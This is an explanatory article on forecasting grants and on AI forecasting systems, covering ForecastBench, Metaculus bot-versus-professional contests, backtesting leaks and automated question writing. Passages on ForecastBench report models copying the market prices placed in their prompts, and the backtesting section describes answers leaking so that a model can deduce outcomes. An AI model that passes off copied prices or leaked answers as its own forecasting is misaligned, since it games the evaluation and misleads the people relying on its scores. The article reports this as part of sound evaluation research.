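Some of the money went to sites that anyone can use. One person who replied to Abramovitch argued that tens of thousands of people get information from Metaculus and Manifold every day, although far fewer make forecasts there. They compared this to Wikipedia, which they said has done more good than spending the same money on encyclopedia writers would have. On this view, the benefits are spread across everyone who looks something up, so nobody should expect to trace them to a few important decisions.

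Abramovitch thought the market could pay for this. Polymarket and Kalshi, another betting exchange, have each raised billions of dollars. But he said that much of what they offer is odds on basketball players and on the price of bitcoin in the next five minutes. He also acknowledged that markets work badly for questions many years away. Questions about AI risk are often that distant, and a subsidy makes the most sense for such questions because betting companies have the least reason to provide forecasts on them. The Swift Centre thought hundreds of thousands of dollars would be reasonable for maintaining core platforms such as Metaculus, but it would rather put money into helping institutions use forecasts.

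One commenter had posted questions on Metaculus because they wanted to know the answers, but the forecasts tended not to change their mind because few people usually made them. The commenter suggested that funders pay forecasters to answer important questions.

That may not take many people. Abramovitch would rather ask three smart people, and the economist replied that this is also a form of forecasting. In the economist's research, averaging forecasts cut the squared error by about 60%, and much of the benefit came from the first five people. A funder with one question may therefore do well to pay a handful of knowledgeable people instead of maintaining a platform for thousands.

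### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began making forecasting grants in 2015 and made forecasting a separate programme in 2024. By then it was already using forecasts itself. It says its grantmakers often put probabilities on what a grant will achieve, then use the results to test and improve their judgement. It doesn't say which grants these forecasts have changed.

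Coefficient Giving planned grants of $8 million to $10 million through its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which accepted applications until 6 February 2026. The request asked for forecasts that could guide action, and gave a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45% to 60% as an example of a forecast that wouldn't tell most people what to do. On 25 February the organisation announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still consider the applications it had received, but expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March.

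Neither notice gives a reason for the closure. Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI, so the closure doesn't necessarily mean that it judged forecasting unhelpful after reading the confidential case studies FRI shares with its funders. One commenter thought the change would make those grants more useful, because they would presumably have to meet the same criteria as each fund's other grants. A forecasting project would then compete directly with other ways of making AI safer. Abramovitch was glad to see the fund close, but had no strong view on which fund the money came from and expected Coefficient Giving to keep spending at least $5 million on forecasting in 2026 or 2027.

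## Will AI forecasters remove the limits of human crowds?

By 2026, AI forecasters were a cheaper way to get a forecast than paying for a platform or a panel. An AI forecaster is a language model inside a program that makes it research a question, look at parts of the question separately and usually combine several answers into one probability. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system built by FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, with an explanation and 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system from Preseen said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Alexander thought hiring a team of superforecasters would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks.

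### What supporters hope for

The low price matters most for conditional questions, which need several forecasts each. The 75 questions in FRI's *Conditional Trees* study each required three. At $8 per forecast, an AI system could produce all 225 forecasts for $1,800 and repeat them every month.

AI forecasters' capacity to make many forecasts might also help narrow the gap between a conditional forecast and a policy's real effect. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), written after conversations with FRI staff, Alexander describes one approach. A forecaster lists, say, ten background facts that could influence both the policy and the outcome, then compares futures that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to work through but feasible for an AI. At least one company is trying something like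 this, but nobody has studied how well it works.

AI systems are also unproven at ordinary conditional forecasts. When FRI tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these forecasts than on simple questions. The staff Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters at conditional forecasting. To test causal forecasts, FRI is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

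AI forecasters also write out their reasons. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), by Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, sets explanations from three AI systems beside forecasts from Metaculus and from experts, who answered questions about only six of the events. Such explanations can help readers form their own forecasts. For example, FutureSearch's system wrote that halving colds by 2040 would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration", so a reader who expects AI to speed up medicine can see why their own estimate should be higher.

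Organisations that run a model on their own computers can also let it read confidential documents they would never show to a crowd, such as unpublished safety test results. But the strongest systems tend to search the web and use several companies' models, so a private version would probably be less accurate.

### ForecastBench

FRI runs ForecastBench, the only benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions about the future, so no model can have memorised the answers. Software generates half of them, the "dataset questions", from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half, the "market questions", come from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and a platform run by RAND.

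The superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. FRI therefore adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. Suppose the market says 70%, a forecaster says 80% and the event happens. The adjusted score is

0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05

and the minus sign means that the forecaster beat the market.

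In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. FRI later reported that several systems had probably caught up by July 2026, the best of them from Cassi AI. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, which is much weaker support for parity. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. FRI warned that the adjustment it uses to compare AI systems with superforecasters becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for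 autumn 2026.

### Bots against professionals

In a more direct contest, Metaculus has ten of its professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, and hides their forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It then compares the combined forecast of the professionals with that of ten leading bots, chosen for their results on other questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%.

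| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals still haven't lost to the bots, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found their latest lead far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring. Metaculus reported that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 spring questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

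Bots have also beaten people in open competition. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi. This profit is weaker evidence of good judgement than it sounds, because a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, more than any person has time to check.

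In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judged that language models were close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. He had doubted that they could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but changed his mind when they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. He works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the answer.

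It is less clear how much better AI forecasters can get. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue against worrying about superintelligence in the near term, have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think chance decides much of what happens and people are already near the limit of accuracy. Parity in 2026 is consistent with both their view and Alexander's expectation that bots will be well ahead by mid-2027 if they keep improving at the same rate.

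### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a direct commercial interest in their staying ahead of AI. Its *Not So Fast*, published eight days after FRI's announcement, objects that FRI compared AI systems that keep improving with two-year-old results from human forecasters. Those forecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although Tetlock's research found that teamwork makes superforecasters more accurate.

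It also complains that many market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It says its clients' problems involve new situations with little data.

The most serious objection in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* is that models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The piece quotes FRI's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

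*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries did significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to showing that they could beat it, and luck alone would produce about two such results among that many entries. But other people had singled out these two before the analysis, so it is fair to take their results more seriously than if they had been picked afterwards.

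On FRI's published scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. FRI's basic test models scored 51.5 on market questions when they weren't given the market price and 68.1 when they were. Copying the price unchanged would have scored about 71. These models lacked the search tools that the leading systems use, but the result suggests how much a model's score can depend on other people's bets. Copying doesn't by itself make the comparison unfair to people, because the superforecasters saw the prices too and some relied on them. But it does make ForecastBench a poor guide to questions that have no well-informed market, such as those about extinction.

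Metaculus' contests avoid several of these problems, since the professionals make new forecasts each season and the bots can't see their answers. In July, Good Judgment cited those contests to support its own case, saying that the professionals had always led "by a large margin". That was true of the 2024 and 2025 results, but the two from 2026 have made the claim out of date.

### Tests on events that have already happened

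Live questions take months to resolve, so developers often "backtest" a system by giving it only the information available at some past date and asking it to predict what came next. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which the answers still leak to the system. This leakage undermines what looks like a great advantage over human forecasters, who can't forget the news on request.

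Testing a model only on questions that have already resolved can reveal the answers. Suppose a developer in 2025 uses an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, because it has already resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the test is in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no". In one earlier dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

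Search engines also leak later information into results restricted by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" in pages from before 2020, many results were about American politics, because the search engine ranked pages using the meaning the phrase took on in 2021. Companies' stated knowledge cutoffs for their models are also unreliable. A version of GPT-4o responded that it had no information about a November 2023 meeting, but gave the date after a user told it that its cutoff was in that month. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the meeting beforehand.

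These problems make it hard to find out whether AI can forecast decades ahead. Alexander writes that the ideal test would be to remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and ask it to forecast them. But any knowledge the developers failed to remove would look like foresight.

Live benchmarks avoid leaks but can still reward gambling. Suppose every question depends on the same 50/50 election. A bot that answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, while one that picks a winner with certainty gets 0 (perfect) or 1, which is worse on average. But if eight bots each pick at random, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one gets a perfect score and tops the table. Questions about AI progress depend on each other in much the same way, so the bot that predicts them best in a given year may simply have bet on fast progress.

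### A system that writes its own questions

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how FutureSearch automated the part of forecasting that Wentworth considered the bottleneck. The system started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. AI agents searched the web for background, proposed 14,073 questions and added precise criteria. Other agents then rejected any question that seemed trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve automatically. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, all due to resolve by the end of 2025.

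Three copies of an AI agent later looked up each answer, and a fourth agent stepped in if they disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the questions by hand, at 13 minutes each. Checking the full set at that speed would have taken about 325 hours. The expert thought three of the 100 should be annulled and found four errors in the automatic rulings. Bosse and colleagues therefore estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, but the new questions had only three months in which something could go wrong.

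Outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of the questions were slightly less positive, calling 8% flawed and another 17% trivial or uninteresting. But the set separated strong models from weak ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. The set was also large enough to show that breaking questions into parts improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132, a difference too small for a 30-question human tournament to detect.

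### What gets easier

Cheap AI forecasts largely remove the problem of effort. An AI system will read 200 sources about the common cold to answer a question that a volunteer might only skim. Researchers can ask many questions and still have each one considered carefully, without waiting for volunteers to take an interest.

Forecasts given without reasons are also less of a problem with AI, because a customer can ask the system for its reasoning, then change an assumption and ask again. Companies may still keep their methods secret.

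Vague concepts are as hard to turn into clear questions as before. FutureSearch's pipeline produced clear questions partly by discarding unclear ones, and its largest topics were regulation, government policy and the economy. Its filters would probably reject a question such as whether a research agenda has "succeeded". On complex topics in Good Judgment's trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data and missed the political context. Alexander thinks people can avoid the problem by asking an AI the question they meant instead of one a judge could rule on. The answer may be more relevant, but nobody can score it.

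### Asking AI about the danger of AI

Metaculus now has a tool called Autocast that forecasts any question a user types in. *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a livestream in which Hanania and Metaculus' director of product asked it whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. One reason human forecasters give low answers to such questions is that they might not live to collect a prize for a correct high one. AI forecasters don't need a prize, so this reason doesn't apply to them. But developers still have to judge an AI forecaster by questions that resolve, and about 71% of those in FutureSearch's set resolved "no". Its scores would not show whether its answers about extinction were ten times too high or too low.

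Forecasts about AI itself already show signs of a problem. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September. Some experts told him that forecasters might have made one large mistake about AI progress that affected many related questions, and that they could do better from now on. Others suspected that the usual method of starting from how often things happened in the past works less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws.

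Metaculus's instructions to its own bots show how the second problem could spread. Every model receives the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound for most elections and wars, but in a field where the status quo keeps changing, it could make dozens of bots err in the same direction. According to FRI's staff, telling an AI to assume fast progress doesn't help much, because the AI just raises its answers to every question about AI without working out what that progress would lead to.

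Alexander wants to ask AI forecasters which strategies would most reduce existential risk, but doesn't know whether he can trust them. He asked two systems about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, a goal that his movement has put a lot of money and energy into. FutureSearch's system estimated a 1% chance and Preseen's 2.2%. He rejected both forecasts, arguing that such a treaty was unlike anything the systems had been tested on, but admitted that rejecting them was "a bad look". His reason is fair given how superforecasters have done on AI, but people who trust AI forecasts only when they like the answer won't learn much from them.

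The agreement between the two systems adds little, since they may have learned from much the same text and read the same web pages. If forecasters' errors all have the same variance, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, averaging n forecasts leaves this fraction of the original variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

Averaging ten forecasters with independent errors reduces the error variance to 10% of a single forecaster's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten reduces it only to 64%, and averaging a thousand to just over 60%. Adding weak forecasters can also make the average less accurate. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while a team of the best ten scored −0.26.

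Developers try to find models that make different mistakes. The best open-source bot in Metaculus' spring tournament included xAI's Grok for this reason. Developers can tell which models err differently by comparing old forecasts with outcomes, but they can't do this for forecasts of extinction. Reciprocal scoring wouldn't help either, because it would reward similar models for sharing a mistake.
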